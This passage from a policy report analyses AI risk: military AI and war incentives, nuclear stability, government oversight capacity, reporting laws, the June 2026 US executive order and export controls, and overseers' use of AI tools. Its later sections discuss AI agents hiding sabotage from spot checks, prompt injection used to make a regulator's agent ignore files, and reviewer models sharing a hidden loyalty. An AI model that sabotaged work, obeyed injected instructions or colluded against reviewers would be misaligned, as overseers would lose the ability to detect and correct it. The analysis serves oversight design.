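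Europe is trying to reduce its dependence by building computing centres. Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (2026) reports that the European Commission plans seven AI "gigafactories" for about €30 billion. That is around 5 percent of the capital investment forecast for the five largest American technology companies in 2026. The EU's envoy for industrial AI has proposed raising Europe's share of the world's computing capacity to 15 percent by 2030, according to EUbusiness' *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (2026).

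More computing capacity would let Europeans run open-weight models in Europe and keep running them during a dispute. The new data centres would probably still use mostly American-designed chips. But installed chips would keep working if a government blocked further sales, so the effects of a cutoff would be gradual, as they would be for open-weight models.

### When a lead creates a reason to fight

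Models of conflict usually treat war as a failure of bargaining. Fighting destroys lives and resources, so both sides would normally do better to agree on roughly what a war would have given them. James Fearon explained in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) why bargaining can fail when power is shifting. A state that expects to become weaker can't trust its rival to honour today's bargain once the rival is stronger.

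Suppose two states dispute something worth 100 units, and each would lose 10 units in a war, whoever wins. A state that fights now can expect 100 times its chance of winning, minus 10. If it waits, it gets a settlement that reflects its chance of winning a year later.

| State | Chance of winning now | Chance in a year | Value of fighting now | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader about to lose its AI lead | 70% | 50% | 60 | 50 |
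| Rival that expects to fall far behind | 50% | 30% | 40 | 30 |
| Rival that expects to fall slightly behind | 50% | 45% | 40 | 45 |

A state is tempted to fight when it expects its chance of winning to fall so much that it would lose more by waiting than by going to war. A state with a temporary lead is therefore tempted to attack before the lead disappears, while its rival is tempted to strike first if the lead is still growing.

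Leads in AI can disappear quickly. The House chairs cite a September finding by an American developer that the newest open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu could build complete cyberattacks about as well as Mythos Preview could five months earlier. A government planning to exploit its advantage in hacking would have had to act within months.

Misjudgement makes the problem worse. Suppose the rival doesn't know whether the leader's AI programme will leave it far behind or only slightly behind. Waiting is worth 30 to the rival if it ends up far behind and 45 if it ends up slightly behind, while fighting is worth 40 in both cases. The rival then does better by attacking if it puts the probability of falling far behind above one third, so it could start a war even when it would have fallen only slightly behind.

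Governments can easily misjudge how deeply a rival uses AI. Horowitz points out that a rival's progress in AI is much harder to observe than the construction of an aircraft carrier, so governments will tend to assume the worst. Satellite images can show data centres, but not how well an army's staff have learned to use the models running inside them. A government also can't easily reassure its rival, because revealing what its systems can't do would show the rival where to attack.

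*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Perry World House, 2025) presents a disagreement among researchers over whether the most dangerous moment is the ambiguous period before anyone has human-level AI or the rapid race itself. The two dangers are compatible in the bargaining model, because ambiguity makes states misjudge the coming shift in power and a race makes the actual shift larger.

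### Nuclear weapons and the fear of losing them

Nuclear weapons change the calculation because a war fought with them would destroy far more than a state could win. *Emerging Technologies and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Trinkunas and Lin, 2026) defines strategic stability as a condition in which rivals deter each other and have no rational reason to escalate to nuclear use. It depends on second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. Uneven adoption of AI would be most dangerous if it let one side find and destroy the other's nuclear weapons before the other could use them.

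In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz describes how this might happen. Drones could track missile launchers on roads, sensors in narrow stretches of sea could detect submarines, and AI could combine the data almost in real time. As tracking improves, the chance of finding every launcher stays low at first and then rises steeply. Suppose a country has 20 mobile launchers, and an attacker destroys each one it finds. If the attacker has a 50 percent chance of finding each launcher, its chance of finding all 20 is about one in a million. At 80 percent it is about 1 percent, and at 95 percent it is 36 percent.

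Even then, retaliation would be more likely than not, so attacking would be irrational for most leaders. (The launchers' chances of survival also wouldn't be independent, since cloud or a good decoy could hide several at once.) But the country with the launchers might not feel safe relying on its enemy to act rationally. It could launch as soon as its sensors indicated an attack, or give local commanders advance permission to fire.

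The state that is behind may therefore take the greatest risks with AI. Horowitz argues that states more confident in their second-strike capability are less likely to integrate AI in ways that allow escalation at machine speed. A state that fears losing its weapons in the first minutes of a war has more reason to automate its warning system, and may have fewer resources to test it. In 1983, a Soviet warning system falsely reported incoming American missiles, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it an error. An officer who had learned to trust an AI system might not question such a warning, and a fully automated system would have no officer to question it.

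### Why slow armies may be safer

Horowitz also argues that these fears are exaggerated. Armed forces want weapons that work, and they test them strictly. The difficulty of validating AI is already a major obstacle to its use in the American military. Leaders dislike giving up control over whether a conflict escalates. In 2022 the US government committed to keeping a human involved in all actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons.

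Slow adoption also makes short leads less tempting. If an army needs two years to train with a new system and trust it, a five-month lead in models is of little use on the battlefield. In the bargaining example, the chance of winning then changes by a few percentage points a year instead of twenty, and this smaller shift is less than the cost of war. Cyber operations are the main exception, because a small unit can use a new model within days.

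This argument works best when all the major powers are slow. If one army adopts quickly and its rival doesn't, the rival's caution widens the gap. Horowitz expects governments to feel pressure to hurry whether military AI spreads slowly or quickly. If it spreads slowly, they fear rivals will gain a lead they can't copy, and if it spreads quickly, they have to move fast just to keep up. Caution about nuclear weapons may also not extend to conventional ones. A conventional war fought at machine speed could make leaders fear losing before they had time to think, and push them towards hasty nuclear postures they would otherwise avoid.

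Slow adoption gives governments more time, but this helps only if they use it. About 60 countries have endorsed a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, and Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on a Cold War agreement about incidents at sea. Cooperation is still falling behind adoption, according to the February article *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026). An incidents agreement could stop an accident from looking like an attack, but it would do less to reduce worst-case assumptions, since states have little reason to report the systems they most want to hide.

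## Can governments and other overseers keep up?

An agreement on military AI, like a safety law, needs somebody who can tell whether the parties are keeping it. Oversight capacity is the ability of governments, auditors and staff to see, understand and correct what AI systems and their owners do. It has four parts, and risk models tend to make a convenient assumption about each:

| Part of oversight | What an overseer has to do | What risk models commonly assume |
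|---|---|---|
| Seeing | Find out which AI systems are in use, and for what | Dangerous systems become visible through a release or an economic boom |
| Understanding | Work out what the systems can do and are doing | Tests before release are enough |
| Deciding in time | Choose a response before the harm occurs | Institutions use whatever time they have |
| Enforcing | Make the owner comply | A government that wants to stop a company can |

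Most of the economic models contain no overseer. The overseers in *AI 2027* either never see the internal models or see the evidence against Agent-4 and vote to keep using it.

If an overseer does one part badly, doing the others well may help little. Suppose an overseer has an 80 percent chance of success at each part, given success at the earlier ones. Its chance of stopping a dangerous project is then 0.8⁴, or 41 percent. If its chance of seeing the project is only 20 percent, its chance of stopping it falls to 10 percent. Perfecting one of the other three parts would raise that only to 13 percent, while doubling the chance of seeing the project would raise it to 20 percent.

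### How much AI governments use

Vaintrob worried that governments would adopt AI too late to do this work. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) has the most detailed count for the United States. It draws on job listings, official memoranda, public submissions, interviews with technologists at eight agencies, and the lists of AI uses that agencies have to compile. In 2025, 41 agencies listed more than 3,600 uses, 69 percent more than in 2024 and five times as many as in 2023, although clearer reporting instructions probably account for some of the growth.

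Five large agencies accounted for over half of the uses, and the large agencies are pulling away:

| Size of agency | Agencies reporting in 2025 | Average uses in 2024 | Average uses in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large (over 15,000 employees) | 13 | 114 | 211 |
| Midsize | 17 | 32 | 48 |
| Small (under 1,000 employees) | 11 | 4 | 5 |

These averages don't show that small agencies use less AI per employee. An agency with 500 employees and 5 AI uses has one use per 100 employees, while one with 60,000 employees and 211 uses has one per 284. But testing an AI system at all takes a minimum level of skill, which a small agency may not have. Many regulators are midsize or small, including the commissions that oversee nuclear plants and the power grid.

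The lists are also a poor measure of how deeply agencies use AI. A chatbot for drafting emails and a system that screens millions of benefit claims each count as one use, and nearly 60 percent of the uses whose status is known are still at the pilot stage or earlier. Most importantly, agencies mainly use AI for their own work, such as health care, benefits and law enforcement. Processing benefit claims faster doesn't help anyone test a frontier model, so the growth in uses is weak evidence of growing oversight capacity.

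The US government has trouble overseeing even its own AI. Agencies classed 445 of their 2025 uses as "high-impact", which requires them to describe their testing, monitoring and appeal procedures. Brookings found that more than 85 percent of the high-impact uses already in operation were missing some of the required information. Agencies had also downgraded 32 uses from the sensitive category since 2024, including nine that the Justice Department uses for law enforcement. In over half of these cases, they cited the new definition, which covers AI that is the "principal basis" for an outcome, whereas the old one covered AI that "significantly influences" it. Regulators shouldn't expect complete answers from private companies when the White House can't get them from its own agencies.

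Comparable figures for other governments are scarce. An autumn 2023 survey by Britain's National Audit Office found that 37 percent of 87 government bodies had deployed AI, mostly for a few uses each. The survey is too old to show how widely British government bodies use AI now, and it is hard to compare with the American figures, which count uses rather than bodies.

### Staff and budgets

Only about 3 percent of the technical jobs that the US government has advertised since 2016 mention AI. Brookings counts 160 listings for full-time jobs requiring AI expertise between the start of 2025 and its April 2026 report. Pay is one obstacle. *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, from the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the Trump administration, compares the 2025 pay ceiling of $195,200 for most federal employees with median pay of over $500,000 for software engineers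 at AI companies. Recruits may also have to sell most of their shares in technology companies.

The institute wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the civilian office that tests frontier models, a legal basis and more money. Congress set aside up to $10 million for CAISI's predecessor in 2024. Britain's AI Security Institute has had around £66 million a year and over 100 technical staff. The EU's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models under the AI Act, had more than 125 employees in 2025, including lawyers and administrators. Anthropic alone has more than 3,500 employees (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*).

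An overseer doesn't need as many people as the company it oversees, just as a tax office doesn't need an inspector for every accountant. METR's small team learned a lot about Anthropic in 11 weeks because the company gave it access. But a team that size can't examine several developers continuously, and it needs each developer's permission.

### Seeing what runs inside a company

Laws could require companies to give overseers access, but most AI laws focus on products. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) traces this focus to product safety law, which assumes that a company develops a product and then sells it, that the danger comes from customers' use, and that legal duties begin with the sale. But an AI company can use a model in its own research for months, retrain it repeatedly and never sell it.

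Some laws may not cover internal deployment, or may cover it but provide no way to enforce the rules. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, would require developers of advanced AI to hand over code and model weights on request. Its main sanction is a ban on deployment, which the bill defines as giving access to someone outside the company. A developer that kept its model internal could ignore the request without triggering the ban.

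The EU's AI Act probably covers internal deployment, because it applies to systems that companies put into service for their own use. It exempts systems built solely for scientific research, but Kwon and Casper argue that systems used to speed up commercial model development shouldn't qualify. Even so, developers must provide a detailed report on a model only when they place it on the market. For a purely internal model, European regulators mostly get a general description of the company's safety procedures.

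Internal models also keep changing, which creates another gap in oversight. Both the EU's code of practice and the American state laws let the company judge which changes are important enough to report. Suppose a company makes 20 changes in a quarter, each improving a model's capabilities by 2 percent, and reports only individual changes above 10 percent. By the end of the quarter, the model is 49 percent more capable (1.02²⁰ ≈ 1.49) and the company has reported nothing. If the 10 percent threshold applied to the total change since the last report, the company would have to report at the fifth improvement.

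The hardest gap to close is in information. An internal model doesn't attract the complaints, press coverage and independent tests that a product on the market does. A regulator may need to know how much computing power went into a model to establish that the law applies, but may have no right to ask until it has done so. Kwon and Casper contrast this with nuclear power, where government inspectors work on site.

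### Reporting duties in California and New York

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act address internal use more fully than most laws do. The comparison of the duties they impose is based on Kwon and Casper, who examined the laws as they stood in January 2026.

| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 2027 |
| Registration of large developers | No | Yes, with renewal every two years |
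| Confidential summaries of risks from internal use | Every quarter | Every quarter |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes, for staff with safety duties | No |
| Independent check of what companies report | No | No |

The two laws partly make up for each other's weaknesses. New York will have a list of the developers it should watch, and California protects the employees most likely to know about a problem. A developer covered by both has to meet New York's shorter deadline and allow California's anonymous complaints.

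Neither law does much to reveal a danger before something goes wrong. Both require a company to review its risk assessments before it uses a model "extensively" internally, but neither defines "extensively". The quarterly reports are summaries that leave out the test data a regulator would need to check them. Incident reports come only after an incident, and much of the harm may be done before one is due. In the PaperCut campaign, an attacker compromised almost 400 organizations in about two days, while New York gives companies 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois passed a law in July 2026 that will require annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028.

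Regulators could define internal deployment of a model by how a company uses it, for example whether the company relies on its work or lets it operate with reduced safeguards. This definition tracks risk closely but depends on honest reporting. Regulators could instead apply the rules once a company uses more than a set amount of computing power to run a model. That is easier to verify, but it could cover a harmless system that summarizes millions of documents and miss a dangerous one that only chooses the next experiments. Kwon and Casper point out that penalties deter only companies that expect to get caught, and that insiders may be the only reliable source of evidence.

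### The US government's decisions in June 2026

The US government had to make quick decisions about frontier models in 2026, and its methods changed within days. President Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI on June 2. Twelve days earlier, according to Lawfare, the White House had cancelled a signing ceremony hours before it was due to begin, reportedly after calls from technology leaders. The signed order shortened the government's proposed early access to models, which had been 90 days.

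According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), the order gave the Treasury 60 days to work with two security agencies on a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The test would determine which models count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers could then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they released it to other trusted partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The order explicitly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

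On June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) reports that the directive also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic said it had to disable the models for every customer to comply.

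Two weeks later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, at the government's request. OpenAI objected that such a process shouldn't "become the long-term default", according to the risk intelligence company RANE (2026). The Commerce Department lifted its controls on June 30 after a review of the security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and Anthropic began restoring access on July 1. A week later, the administration cleared GPT-5.6 for a general launch.

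### Capacity or improvisation

The episode is strong evidence that the US government can enforce a decision against an AI company, and can even get one to delay a launch without issuing an order.

The export-control directive is much weaker evidence that the government can understand models and decide about them in time. The government issued it 50 days before its own classified test for assessing models was due, on August 1. It also acted after customers had access, which would have been too late if Anthropic had published the models' weights.

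Export controls were also poorly targeted, because they sort people by nationality, which has little to do with how likely someone is to misuse a model. A hospital in Ohio lost access along with everyone else. Yet the directive, as Xinhua describes it, did not stop Anthropic's American employees from using the models internally, which is the most important use for anyone worried about automated AI research.

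Critics from different political camps have reached similar conclusions. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that the order had in practice created a mandatory approval system. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but objects that the administration made the decision in near-total secrecy while already fighting Anthropic in court. It warns that a president could secretly give one political party early access to a model and deny it to the other. A White House official denied that the government approves releases, according to *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

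A more favourable reading is that the government was building a process and had to act before the process was ready. In *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, Olaizola Rosenblat (2026) sees the order as a basis for a workable system and criticizes it mainly for not being mandatory. Governments often improvise before they write rules, and a month is very little time to build a testing regime.

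To tell the two apart, we would need to know whether different officials, given the same test results for another company's model, would reach the same decision. Outsiders can't check this. The administration reportedly finished its framework in August, but Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, found it still unpublished in October and unclear about which models it covers. Wilson Sonsini (2026), another law firm, notes that the order sets no deadlines for the government's answers and gives developers little ability to contest a classification. On this evidence, the government mostly improvised in June, though it had real power to enforce its decisions.

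The order may also have moved testing away from the people best able to do it. Lawfare reports that it gave the central role to security agencies instead of the civilian standards office that had run the government's evaluations of frontier models. Security agencies know more about hacking, but their assessments are harder for Congress, the courts and other governments to examine.

A longer review would give testers more time, but it would also delay the model's release. At METR's current doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of tasks that the best models can complete grows by about 21 percent in 30 days and 77 percent in 90. During the review, the developer can keep using its model for research while hospitals and other defenders wait for access. To get 90 days of testing without this delay, a government would have to begin while the model was still internal.

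### Anthropic's workers and their agents

Even complete access doesn't guarantee understanding, because a company's own staff may not know everything its AI is doing. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, October 2026) reports that the working hours of the company's AI agents overtook those of its employees in March and were six times as high by August.

The study estimated how long employees would need just to read what their agents produce in a week. It assumed a reading speed of 250 words a minute. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, gives the results by department:

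| Department | Hours needed to read a week's output | Share of a 40-hour week |
|---|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 | 30% |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 | 65% |
| Finance and accounting | 43 | 108% |
| Engineering and research | 424 | 1,060% |

For non-technical employees as a whole, reading everything would take about half the working week. In engineering and research it would take 424 hours a week, which is impossible because a week has only 168. At the assumed reading speed, an engineer would have over six million words to read each week. A quarterly summary sent to a regulator would cover 13 such weeks, or about 83 million words for each engineer.

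Nobody needs to read all of this. Much of it is presumably code that automatic tests can check, or intermediate work that the agent later discards. Managers don't read everything their human staff write either. The main concern for oversight is what a spot check is likely to miss.

An engineer who spends ten hours a week reading a random sample of the 424 hours' worth would see about 2.4 percent of it. If an agent repeats a mistake in 50 separate places, the engineer has about a 70 percent chance of seeing at least one of them (1 − 0.976⁵⁰). If the agent inserts a single hidden flaw, the chance is 2.4 percent. Spot checks are therefore reasonable for catching carelessness but poor for catching the deliberate sabotage that Stix and colleagues describe. Checking the riskiest actions first would improve the odds if someone can identify them.

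Agents don't make oversight easy. Hochstein reports an engineer's complaint that they ask for help with trivial problems as urgently as with serious ones. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, agents spent 80 percent of the elapsed time in Claude sessions waiting for a person. People holding up that much work will feel pressure to approve things quickly, and one employee described an "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible and use Claude for everything.

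Heavy AI use could help overseers in one way. Private meetings and direct messages that leave no record are "discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace", according to the study, presumably because agents can't use information that nobody wrote down. An auditor might therefore find more written evidence at Anthropic than at an ordinary company, but the important parts would be hard to find.

A longer-term problem is the supply of people qualified to oversee AI. The junior share of Anthropic's technical staff fell from 21 percent in early 2025 to 14 percent, and the junior share of its technical hires fell from 27 to 9 percent. The company now looks for people with good judgement who can work independently. Hochstein objects that senior engineers start out as junior ones, so if the whole industry hired this way, it would eventually run out of people able to judge the agents' work. That would also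 affect regulators and outside auditors, who recruit from the same pool.

The study is about productivity and doesn't report that anyone missed a dangerous action. Anthropic is also an extreme case. But if attention is already scarce at the company with perhaps the most experience working with AI agents, a government agency won't have enough of it just by adopting AI more deeply.

### AI tools for overseers

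Anthropic's employees cope partly by using more AI. They build tools that show what their agents are doing, have one agent sort the requests of others, and use agents to review other agents' output. The share of interactive Claude sessions devoted to managing agents rose from 10 to 22 percent.

Regulators could use similar tools. An agent could compare a developer's quarterly summary with its incident reports, search a million log entries for attempts to get around a safeguard, or write new tests when a model changes. This would mostly help regulators understand the information they already have more quickly. It would help them less in obtaining information, because an agent can't read logs that the company doesn't have to hand over, and it would help little with enforcement.

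Suppose a regulator spends six weeks of an investigation reading documents and four weeks obtaining them, hearing the company's side and getting a decision approved. An AI system that makes the reading ten times as fast would cut the total from ten weeks to 4.6, and even an infinitely fast one would cut it only to four. Once a regulator has good AI tools, clearer legal powers to obtain information may help more than better tools.

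The security of AI agents is a particular concern for overseers. The America First Policy Institute reports that some agencies have delayed or abandoned agents for lack of clear security standards, and that attackers can hijack an agent by hiding instructions in documents it reads. A regulator's agent would spend much of its time reading documents written by the company under investigation. The company, or a scheming model inside it, could hide instructions telling the agent to ignore certain files.

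An overseer's best available tool may also be a model made by the company it oversees. Suppose a model that writes code overlooks or conceals one dangerous flaw in ten. If a reviewer with independent weaknesses also misses one in ten, only one flaw in a hundred gets past both. If the reviewer is a copy of the first model and misses exactly the same flaws, one in ten still gets through. Real copies would probably fall between these two cases, since a model can catch some of its own mistakes when asked to look again. A deliberately hidden loyalty would be the worst case, because the reviewer might share it.

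A regulator that uses the company's model also gives the company some power over its oversight. The company could raise the price, change how the model behaves, or learn from the regulator's questions what it suspects. Contracts can limit this, but few agencies could easily take over the work themselves. Contractors are already involved in 72 percent of the AI uses that federal agencies have in operation and have described in enough detail to show who does the work.

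Foreign overseers can also lose access to a model because of a dispute in which they have no part. A British or European regulator using Fable 5 to examine AI companies would have lost it this way on June 12. Regulators can protect themselves by using models from competing developers and keeping an open-weight model on their own computers. The open-weight model would lag behind the frontier, which would hardly matter for comparing two reports but could matter a great deal for finding something a frontier model had tried to hide.
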